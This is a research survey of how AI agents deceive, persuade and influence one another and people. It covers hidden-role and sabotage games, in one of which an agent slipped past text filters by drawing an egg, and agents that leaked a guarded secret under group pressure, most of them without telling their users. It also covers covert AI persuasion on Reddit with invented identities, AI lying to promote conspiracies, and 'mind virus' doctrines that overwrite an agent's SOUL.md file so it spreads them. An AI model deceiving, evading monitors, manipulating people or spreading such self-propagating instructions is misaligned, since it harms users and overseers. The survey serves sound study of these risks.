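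When Qwen was wrong and an honest GPT-OSS was right, Qwen switched to the right answer 60% of the time, about ten times as often as it gave up a right answer to a lying GPT-OSS. Across the nine pairings, listeners that took up more correct answers were not reliably easier to mislead, so gullibility doesn't seem to be a single trait. A weaker agent might do much worse in a market, though, because it can check the steps of a maths solution but has no steps to check when told that another buyer has offered $500. Nilayam and colleagues also cite a study by Qu and colleagues (2026), which found that models were easier to mislead than to correct, but the messages they received were scripted rather than written by real models.

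Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, found a similar pattern in adversarial testing, where the tester succeeds more often the more capable it is relative to its target.

### Whether deceiving improves faster than detecting

If models get better at deceiving faster than they get better at detecting deception, two leading models will fool each other more easily than two older ones would. Matching agents by ability would then give them less protection with each generation. Players need both skills in hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us, where a few players secretly work against the rest, who discuss their suspicions and vote to expel someone.

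Early studies found that models were better at lying than at detecting lies. *WOLF* (2025), which introduces a test based on the game Werewolf, reviews several of these studies. In *Hoodwinked* (2023), GPT-4 lied convincingly as the impostor, but players were poor at catching liars. In *OpenDeception*, models often planned to deceive but rarely recognised when others intended to do so. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that *Hoodwinked* also found stronger models to be more effective deceivers because they were more persuasive in discussion.

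Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us: A Sandbox for Measuring and Detecting Agentic Deception*, rated 18 models on how well they deceive and how well they detect deception. Models trained by reinforcement learning, as nearly all leading models now are, were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. This is the most direct evidence that a model can be good at one skill without being equally good at the other.

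Other results make the deceivers look less effective. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers rather than outright lies. They were evasive more often under pressure, but it rarely helped them win. Kao (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of Mafia games and guess who the mafia were. It was less accurate on 35 games between GPT-4o agents than on games between people. This could mean that GPT-4o hides its role well, or that copies of one model sound alike whether or not they are mafia.

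*Lies We Can See* objects more broadly that most of these experiments use one fixed set-up for the agents' memory and planning, so it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the model or from the software around it. Win rates are also ambiguous, because an impostor can win by lying well or because the other players are careless. A cleaner test would use the same model for every player and repeat the game with increasingly capable models. If the impostors won more often as the models improved, the ability to deceive would be improving faster than the ability to detect deception.

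Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a more realistic exercise in the AI Village, where a dozen agents with their own computers and a group chat work on shared projects. The agents built a computer game together. Each morning every agent rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 had to try to sabotage the game by slipping in a reference to an egg unnoticed. The others could vote out anyone they suspected.

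Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded at sabotage on their second attempt. The agents had built tools to scan new code for words connected with eggs, so Opus 4.6 drew the egg as a shape, which the text filters missed. The other agents caught Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had announced its plan in the group chat. The weakest saboteurs were generally clumsy, but capability didn't fully determine success, since Sonnet 4.5 succeeded where the stronger Opus 4.5 failed. The dice also gave the agents unequal chances, and two of the strongest, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2, never had to sabotage anything.

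The defenders in this exercise had to anticipate every kind of egg, while Opus 4.6 needed only one that they had overlooked. This gave the saboteurs an advantage that did not depend on skill at lying. A weaker agent guarding its principal's money is in the same position as the defenders.

### Pressure from groups and from rank

An agent can also sway another when it has authority or when other agents back it up. In November 2026, the software and research firm AE Studio tested whether agents would reveal a secret they had been instructed to protect. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, agents revealed it in 15% of 181 trials in which a group of other agents pressed them for it, compared with 2% on ordinary forums.

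GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs $10 per million output tokens, refused to reveal the secret in all 50 of its trials. Two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash ($1.20) and GLM-5.3 ($4.40), accounted for most of the leaks. Across the whole experiment, 43 agents gave the secret away. Only 8 of them told their users unprompted, though all 43 admitted it when asked directly.

Price is only a rough guide to capability, and these models differed in other ways too. The nine in the experiment came from six developers, according to HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, and the two that leaked most have published weights. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, blamed weaker safeguards in open-weight models. A leak does the same harm to a cheap agent's owner whether the cause is weak safeguards or limited capability, but the two are different: a model may keep a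 secret because its developer trained it to, even if it is no better than others at recognizing a deceptive request.

Another comparison suggests that more capable models are harder to mislead. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) examined groups of models that solved logic puzzles together. When most of the group began with the wrong answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached the right one in only 3.6% of cases. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. Even these stronger models went along with the mistaken majority about two times out of three.

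Rank sways models too, even when it has nothing to do with who is right. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, cast agents as pairs such as a school principal and a teacher, or a manager and an employee. One agent then tried to change the other's mind, for example about whether nuclear power is safe, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded. The percentages of successful attempts for four of the six models were:

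| Model | Subordinate persuades superior | Superior persuades subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% |

Every model was more persuasive as the superior, although its ability was the same in both roles. Agents were also slightly more willing to carry out unsafe requests from a superior. Rank affected persuasion less in larger models within the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, which again suggests that more capable models are harder to sway for bad reasons. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini says the models are simply copying what happens in human conversations.

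These effects are modest, at most about six percentage points, and they concern opinions rather than plain facts. But any agent can easily claim a high rank in a text message. A weak agent that introduces itself as an administrator could gain a little influence over a stronger one, and a strong agent could use the same trick alongside its other advantages.

### Weaker models that mislead stronger ones

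Weaker agents can also mislead stronger ones, often unintentionally. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that accuracy could fall as models of different ability debated a question, even when the stronger models were in the majority. Models often gave up correct answers after reading a peer's faulty reasoning because they tended to agree with it instead of challenging it.

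Nilayam and colleagues saw this happen even when a weaker model did no harm on balance. On questions that required combining several facts, they grouped an honest Qwen-7B with two copies of the stronger Gemma-3-12B. The share of wrong answers that Gemma corrected was 9.7 percentage points higher than in an all-Gemma group, but the share of right answers it abandoned was also 9.3 points higher. Qwen evidently influenced Gemma, but Gemma was not very good at telling when Qwen was right.

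Qwen, instructed to defend wrong answers, had little clear effect on Gemma in the first exchange, but by the fourth round Gemma's accuracy was 4.5 points below that of the all-Gemma group. Although Qwen was the weaker model, it had the advantage of persistence, because it defended the same answer every time while the others kept reconsidering theirs. An extortioner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma gains from the same kind of rigidity. A copy of Gemma with the same instruction lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, so equal ability was no protection either.

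In a game in the AI Village, a sincere but mistaken agent persuaded all the others. DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to have found the word "egg" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's scripts. Every other agent, including more capable ones such as Opus 4.6, voted with DeepSeek to expel GPT-5 for the day. GPT-5 apologised, although it was never a saboteur.

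### Instructions and institutions that help the listener

A principal can reduce some of these mistakes without buying a better model, because they come from how models use their abilities. Anthropic concluded that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own interests and that agreement isn't proof. But the models didn't act on this knowledge unless something prompted them to. For example, agents in the room game became much better at recognising honest warnings when they were told that one of them had inside knowledge.

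A cruder instruction can make an agent resist good arguments as well as bad ones. Vijjini and colleagues described authority bias to the models and told them not to show it. The rate at which superiors persuaded GPT-5 fell to 1.8%, and the rate for subordinates fell to 1.6%. This almost eliminated the bias, but it also left almost no chance of changing GPT-5's mind with a good argument. The small Llama model needed the instruction most but benefited least, changing much less than GPT-5. Superiors still persuaded it 20.7% of the time and subordinates 15.8%.

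Anthropic argues that making all agents more or less trusting can't solve the problem, because it only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. People rely on institutions that make trust depend on the source. Traders have reputations, and courts discount testimony from witnesses who stand to gain but will still hear a lone witness. Agents that meet for the first time have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. In the scout experiment, D's record of lying was useful only to a listener that had kept it. If other agents could consult that record, even one that could never have caught D by itself would have reason to ignore D.

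## Experiments in which AI persuades people

People may themselves be the weaker party when they talk to an AI system. Researchers test this with trials that randomly assign participants to talk to either an AI system or another person. If the trial is large enough, the two groups start out alike, so any clear difference in their opinions afterwards comes from the conversations.

### AI against champion debaters

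Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four such experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who tried to win them over, and rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted longer than 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The effects below are average gains in agreement compared with that group:

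| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
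| Leading AI models | a prompt to persuade by giving information | about 13 |

The human experts had a financial incentive to try hard, since the best could win £1,000 and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues that everyone argued about. Yet the highest estimate for any individual, a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI's. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

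The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but became only 1 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance. The AI in the same experiment was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The donations were real, but participants could give up at most £1, which they had only just received.

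Most of the influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how participants divided a new £1 bonus.

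The format also suited the AI, because everyone typed, nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders couldn't start writing until their partner had replied. Canvassers are presumably better in person, and a friend or family doctor may be more persuasive than any stranger.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that even weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot did little to change people's minds. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

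Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer attitude scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a narrower but still large gap.

The most likely reason is that people in the covert group encountered very few arguments. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may mention economic policy twice in two months. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which people must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments guarantee the first step by paying participants to have the conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through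 a political argument.

A persuader that hides its aim is also limited in what it can say. A chatbot that answered a question about mortgage rates with thirty arguments about tax policy would reveal that aim. And secrecy seems to help little, because people don't resist AI much even when they know what it is doing. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes a study of more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message as AI-generated made it no less persuasive, although most participants believed the label.

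Timing may also explain some of the gap. The open conversation came at the end of the trial, so its effect presumably had less time to fade than the effects of arguments from the first few weeks. If opinions drifted back as they did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the lasting difference between the two treatments would be much smaller than 20 points.

Hidden influence could work better when a user asks for advice on the choice that the AI is meant to influence, as with a shopping assistant, because the AI doesn't have to wait for the topic to come up. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI model, without being told that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases.

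Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI persuasion were as powerful outside experiments as inside them, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. This is a fair challenge, though successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot. An average shift of 1 point among thousands of users could also hide a handful who change drastically, such as those who come to share delusions with a chatbot.

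### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts run largely by AI to post replies on Reddit's r/changemyview, without telling anyone. On this forum, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing whether strangers in a public forum are evenly matched.

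*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its first results, describes the method. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI. The models wrote 16 draft replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The account then posted it, typically after about 15 minutes, so that it didn't reply suspiciously fast.

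| Who replied | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that also had a guess at the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas before | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The first two kinds of AI were better at changing minds than about 98% of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments. According to the team, nobody on the forum voiced a suspicion that the comments came from AI.

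The comparison has weaknesses, however. The team discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted, and authors who disliked a reply may have been more likely to delete their post. The study also compared the AI's best draft out of 16 with all human replies, including hasty ones, although the ranking against individual users is less open to that objection. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. That rate is lower, probably because it includes follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts. A delta is also only a public acknowledgment, and nobody checked whether the authors still held their new opinions a week later.

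A more serious problem is that the AI lied about who it was. The moderators' public statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also objected that the researchers had guessed users' personal details from their posting history. The ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

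Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are talking to people. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, which required no deception.

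The university at first defended publication. Its ethics commission told the moderators that it had no legal power to prevent publication, and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate to the risks, which it considered minimal. But it gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Retraction Watch later learned that the team had not followed some of the commission's recommendations. Reddit then announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that, amid the outcry, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

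Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI's comments, so other researchers can still study its tactics. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed how the accounts adopted identities, signalled authority and aligned themselves with the people they addressed.

### What makes a model persuasive

Much of the AI's advantage in persuasion comes from how fast it can produce relevant claims, so a wide gap in general capability does not necessarily put the weaker party at risk. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, although the models were as capable as before.

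The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This mostly fits the theory that people respond to the amount of information. But by the researchers' figures, the coached debaters made about four or five claims per conversation and were as persuasive as an AI that made about 12. A claim seems to persuade more when a human makes it, perhaps because humans choose their claims better or because readers like a human style.

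Training for persuasion also matters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier paper by Hackenburg and others, compared 19 models on 707 political issues. Extra training to persuade made models up to 51% more convincing, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, and model size and personalisation made less difference. On r/changemyview, though, the AI trained on successful comments did worst. That training may mostly have taught it to write like the forum's users, who rarely earned deltas.

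On Reddit, personal details raised the success rate by only about one percentage point. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring a political message to its reader added little to a single generic message. They also found no large benefit from conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, however, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading one message from it. Conversation may help mainly when it lets the model add more facts.

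Leading models also differ in how persuasive they are. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The difference could reflect capability, or just how each company trains its models to write.

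A model still needs some general capability to persuade people, since one that knows little about housing policy can't produce 37 relevant claims about it. Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, so newer generations have clearly improved. But above the minimum capability, a weaker model with the right training might persuade a person about as well as a much more capable one.

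Techniques that change people's opinions may not change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but a model's effect on attitudes poorly predicted its effect on actions. Conversations with a lot of information were also less effective at getting people to act. For the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore told Claude to focus on what a gift would achieve.

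### Accuracy, argument and manipulation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that, across nearly half a million checked claims, models tended to be less accurate when they put more factual claims into their arguments. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, most of the checked claims were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false ones. The trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy isn't inevitable, since some of the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

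Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Either could produce a ten-point shift on an opinion scale, so an experiment can separate the two only if it varies the methods the AI may use.

*Just the Facts* varied how an AI argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory. The AI lost much of its effect when it had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When it was not told to persuade and only offered relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the usual persuasive prompt, so rhetorical tricks evidently weren't needed. Replies roughly half the usual length almost certainly kept at least half of the effect.

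People who respond to evidence will also respond to invented evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI argued either for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. It changed average belief substantially in both directions. Participants rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards.

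When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting conspiracies. Much of its misleading effect had therefore depended on false claims, which makes this the clearest measurement of manipulation in any of these experiments. Later corrections also reversed the damage. GPT-5.2, one of the most capable models, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy, which protected people it could probably have misled.

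Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked their persuaders but did not vary how truthful they were, so their results can't cleanly separate the effects of accurate and inaccurate claims. Both kinds of claim were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants could barely tell when they were hearing false claims, since the share of inaccurate claims was nearly unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A persuader can take advantage of a listener even with only true claims, because nobody can check 37 of them in 15 minutes.

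The covert trials are even harder to classify. Velez and colleagues' chatbot and the shopping assistants in Salvi and colleagues' study hid their purpose, which is misleading even if every argument they used was sound. On r/changemyview, the AI used invented life stories alongside ordinary arguments, and every version of it was allowed to do so. We therefore can't tell from the success rates how many post authors would have changed their minds if they had read only the arguments.

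*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found, in two studies with 3,208 participants, that a short warning that chatbots can be prompted to persuade or manipulate made people harder to sway. Labels had failed to do this, and the warning may have succeeded because it suggested that the AI might be dishonest. But the warning was general, and one of the studies included conversations in which the AI argued from facts, so it may have made people resist good arguments too, just as suspicious AI agents ignored honest warnings about the death room.

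## Cult-like influence in agent forums and among users

Cult followers stay committed, recruit others and make sacrifices, so an AI that changes someone's opinion for a few months has not necessarily gained a follower. Short experiments can't easily show whether AI agents would do these things for one another. The closest thing to a natural test is Moltbook, a public forum where hundreds of thousands of agents met in early 2026 without anyone matching them by ability.

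Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026. It resembles Reddit, but only AI agents can post, comment and vote, while people can only watch. Posts are sorted into topic forums called submolts. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. As *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out, these agents also do work elsewhere, such as writing code, so a religion that spread on the forum could in principle affect that work.

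An OpenClaw agent typically wakes every four hours or more, reads some posts, and may write something. It relies on files for most of what it remembers between sessions. One of them, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's character, with principles such as "have opinions", according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). OpenClaw puts this file in the prompt whenever the agent wakes. An agent that writes a doctrine into SOUL.md will therefore read it again in every later session, including at work, while one that only praises the doctrine in a comment may have no record of it by the next session.

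The forum closed for about 44 hours at the start of February after a security breach. Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites. Many studies cover only the first days or weeks of the forum's activity. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists several datasets that end by early February, and its own covers 12 days, a short period for detecting lasting devotion.

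### The Molt Church and Emergence

An agent called Memeothy founded the Molt Church, also known as Crustafarianism, the day after the forum opened. Scott Alexander's *Moltbook*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes the church's playful doctrine, which centres on a divine lobster's Claw. The first 64 agents to join became Prophets, who could add verses to its scripture.

One recruiting post told the church's members to look for agents that asked about memory, identity or purpose, and to spread the message to other chat services and their owners' social networks. It also gave an installation command that replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory with the church's versions, so an agent could convert by running it, without first finding the doctrine convincing.

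The other large religion, Emergence, promised agents a path to full consciousness. An agent called TokhyAgent advertised it under hundreds of posts. Emergence's followers honoured Claude 3 Opus, an older model, as a kind of ancestral hero. Alexander wrote that the two religions had dozens or even hundreds of adherents after three days. Most other projects on the site had no members except the agent that started them.

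Cult-like influence requires members who spread the doctrine as well as join, and few members of the Molt Church seem to have spread it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) searched Moltbook posts up to March 18 for ideas that agents passed on to one another. One agent had written most of the posts promoting the church, and fewer than ten posts with the installation command came from anyone else. Other agents briefly kept posting about the church after its main promoter slowed down, but this is weak evidence of lasting commitment. Some of the later interest may also have come from people who had read about the church online.

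There is even less sign that members defended the doctrine against contrary evidence. The doctrine made few claims that evidence could contradict, and Memeothy responded to a rival religion by suggesting that both religions might express the same truth.

The remaining requirement is that followers give something up. Posting uses up an owner's money, but many owners had sent their agents to Moltbook for fun. Alexander proposes a better test, which is whether agents whose religion forbade using software tools on the Sabbath would stop using them at work. He reports no change of this kind and concludes that the site was "not too real yet". Public posts can't show whether he is right, however, because an agent that had installed the church's files might have changed its behaviour where only its owner could see.

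### Who was behind the posts

Even the modest number of adherents may be misleading. Ning Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found the forum's database open to anyone. Wiz also found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

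Owners could also tell their agents what to write. Alexander looked for prompts that people had revealed and found only a handful, mostly variations on "go viral" or "post something provocative". Memeothy's owner said that the agent had founded its church "while I slept", but Alexander doubted that it had kept the church going without human guidance or a standing instruction to do so.

Votes were also unreliable. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, by far the most on the site. Alexander concluded that its owner had found a way to fake votes and was using the agent to promote a cryptocurrency.

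Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to tell human prompting from independent activity by the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule posts at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any moment. Li therefore calculated a coefficient of variation for each agent:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

If the gaps between an agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the coefficient of variation is about 0.2. If they are half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours, the average gap is still 4 hours but the coefficient is about 1.4. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of independent activity and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 27% were below 0.5, 37% were above 1 and 37% were in between.

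*The Moltbook Illusion* then identifies the first agent to post about each of six themes that had attracted wide attention. The first post about the Molt Church came from an agent with a coefficient above 2. Three of the six themes began with irregular agents, one began with an agent in the middle group, and two began with agents that had posted too little to classify. Li concludes that people overwhelmingly drove these themes, but the timing evidence points to human prompting for only half of them.

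Timing is also an imperfect sign of who is in control. An agent may post irregularly because it writes only when something interests it. Outages also distort the measure: an agent with ten four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap has a coefficient of about 1.5, unless the calculation leaves out the outage. A person can also write a religion's founding text into an agent's instructions and then let the agent post on a perfectly regular schedule.

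Short working memory limited what the agents could do on their own. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, could complete about half of a set of programming tasks that take people four hours. Alexander reasoned that an agent could invent a religion and write its manifesto in that time, but not build a lasting following. He expected this limit to ease because the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every five months.

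### Attention that did not last

The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). This attention doesn't show that other agents were devoted to them, and much of it was artificial. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on February 5. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that one person was running the accounts with a script.

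Agents also rarely held conversations. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that about 94% of comments responded directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. This pattern leaves little room for the gradual befriending that human cults often use to recruit, though a leader can still have followers without replying to them.

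Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether influence lasted. They analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the forum's launch to February 8. For each day they ranked agents by PageRank, a measure that gives an agent more weight if other influential agents pay attention to it. Only a handful of agents stood out on any day, and these changed from day to day.

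They also measured whether commenting on a post changed what an agent wrote afterwards. They compared the meaning of the post with that of the agent's own posts before and after the comment, and calculated

influence = average similarity afterwards − average similarity before.

Suppose an agent that usually writes about code comments on a post about the Claw. If the similarity between its own posts and that post then rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the influence is 0.15. Across all the comments, influence scores clustered around zero, much as they did for randomly chosen posts that the agents hadn't commented on. Agents also didn't move towards the subjects that had earned them the most votes.

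In another test, the researchers published 45 posts on Moltbook asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations, so the test gave little evidence that agents widely recognised any user as a leader.

These tests would miss a small cult, because an average near zero can hide a few agents that changed completely, and similarity between posts doesn't measure what agents did at work. But their results make it unlikely that any agent gained broad and lasting influence over the forum in its first twelve days.

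The analyses described here cannot show whether stronger agents were more influential than weaker ones, because they sort agents by timing, activity or subject, not by model. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that agents on Moltbook run on various models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, but that their settings are stored on their owners' machines and aren't visible on the site. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Alexander thought that most were versions of Claude, in which case the differences in ability may have been fairly small.

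Even if researchers knew every agent's model, a link between ability and followers could have other causes. Owners who pay for the best model may also write better instructions, join earlier or intervene more often. To find out whether ability itself attracts followers, researchers would have to assign models to agents at random, as Anthropic did in its office marketplace, and track the agents for months.

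### Eudaemon_0 and the prayer reminder

One well-known agent did adopt a religious idea from another and keep it. The idea came from AI-Noon, an agent whose owner, Ainun Najib, used it to remind his family of Islamic prayer times and to make mathematics videos in Indonesian. On Moltbook, AI-Noon discussed many subjects from the standpoint of Islamic law. For example, when another agent wrote that it felt it had a sister, AI-Noon advised that this probably counted as a real family relationship.

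Eudaemon_0 was one of the forum's most prominent agents. It received 4,462 comments in Li, Li and Zhou's data, more than any other agent but only about 0.24% of the total. It campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, using Claude Connect, an app that the agent's owner had built. Then it wrote a post applying to agents the Islamic distinction between *ikhlas*, acting sincerely for God, and *riya*, acting to impress others. It mentioned the idea so often afterwards that Alexander called it a monomania. He knew of no other agent that had made another agent's idea part of its outlook in this way.

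Eudaemon_0 said that it had learned more about *ikhlas* in a private conversation with AI-Noon. Alexander guessed that they had talked through Claude Connect, and that the app kept AI-Noon's messages in Eudaemon_0's prompt. If so, Eudaemon_0 kept returning to the idea because it reread those messages every time it ran. AI-Noon would not have needed to reason better than Eudaemon_0 to influence it, and both may have run on the same model. Eudaemon_0 was also one of the forum's most coherent agents, so this case does not fit the idea that the cleverest agents gather followers.

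*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. It inspected OpenClaw and concluded that what agents say depends largely on the text the model is given when it writes, including their identity files and instructions. Eudaemon_0 also wasn't clearly a follower, since it spread an idea but showed no special loyalty to AI-Noon and gave up nothing for it.

### Doctrines designed to spread

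Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a controlled test of how much the prompt matters. They studied "mind viruses", ideas that lead agents to pass them on. In one set-up, two agents exchanged messages, and the researchers then deleted the conversation but kept the agents' files. If the second agent had saved the idea with instructions to spread it, that agent went on to meet new agents. The researchers used another model to rewrite the messages over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best.

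Some tests used messages that asked agents to carry out a particular action, such as creating an advertisement. Agents that stored the idea in SOUL.md passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that stored it only in other files did so in 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. If a carrier converts each agent it meets with probability p, the idea spreads exponentially once carriers typically meet more than 1/p new agents. This threshold is about two agents for an idea in SOUL.md and six for one stored elsewhere.

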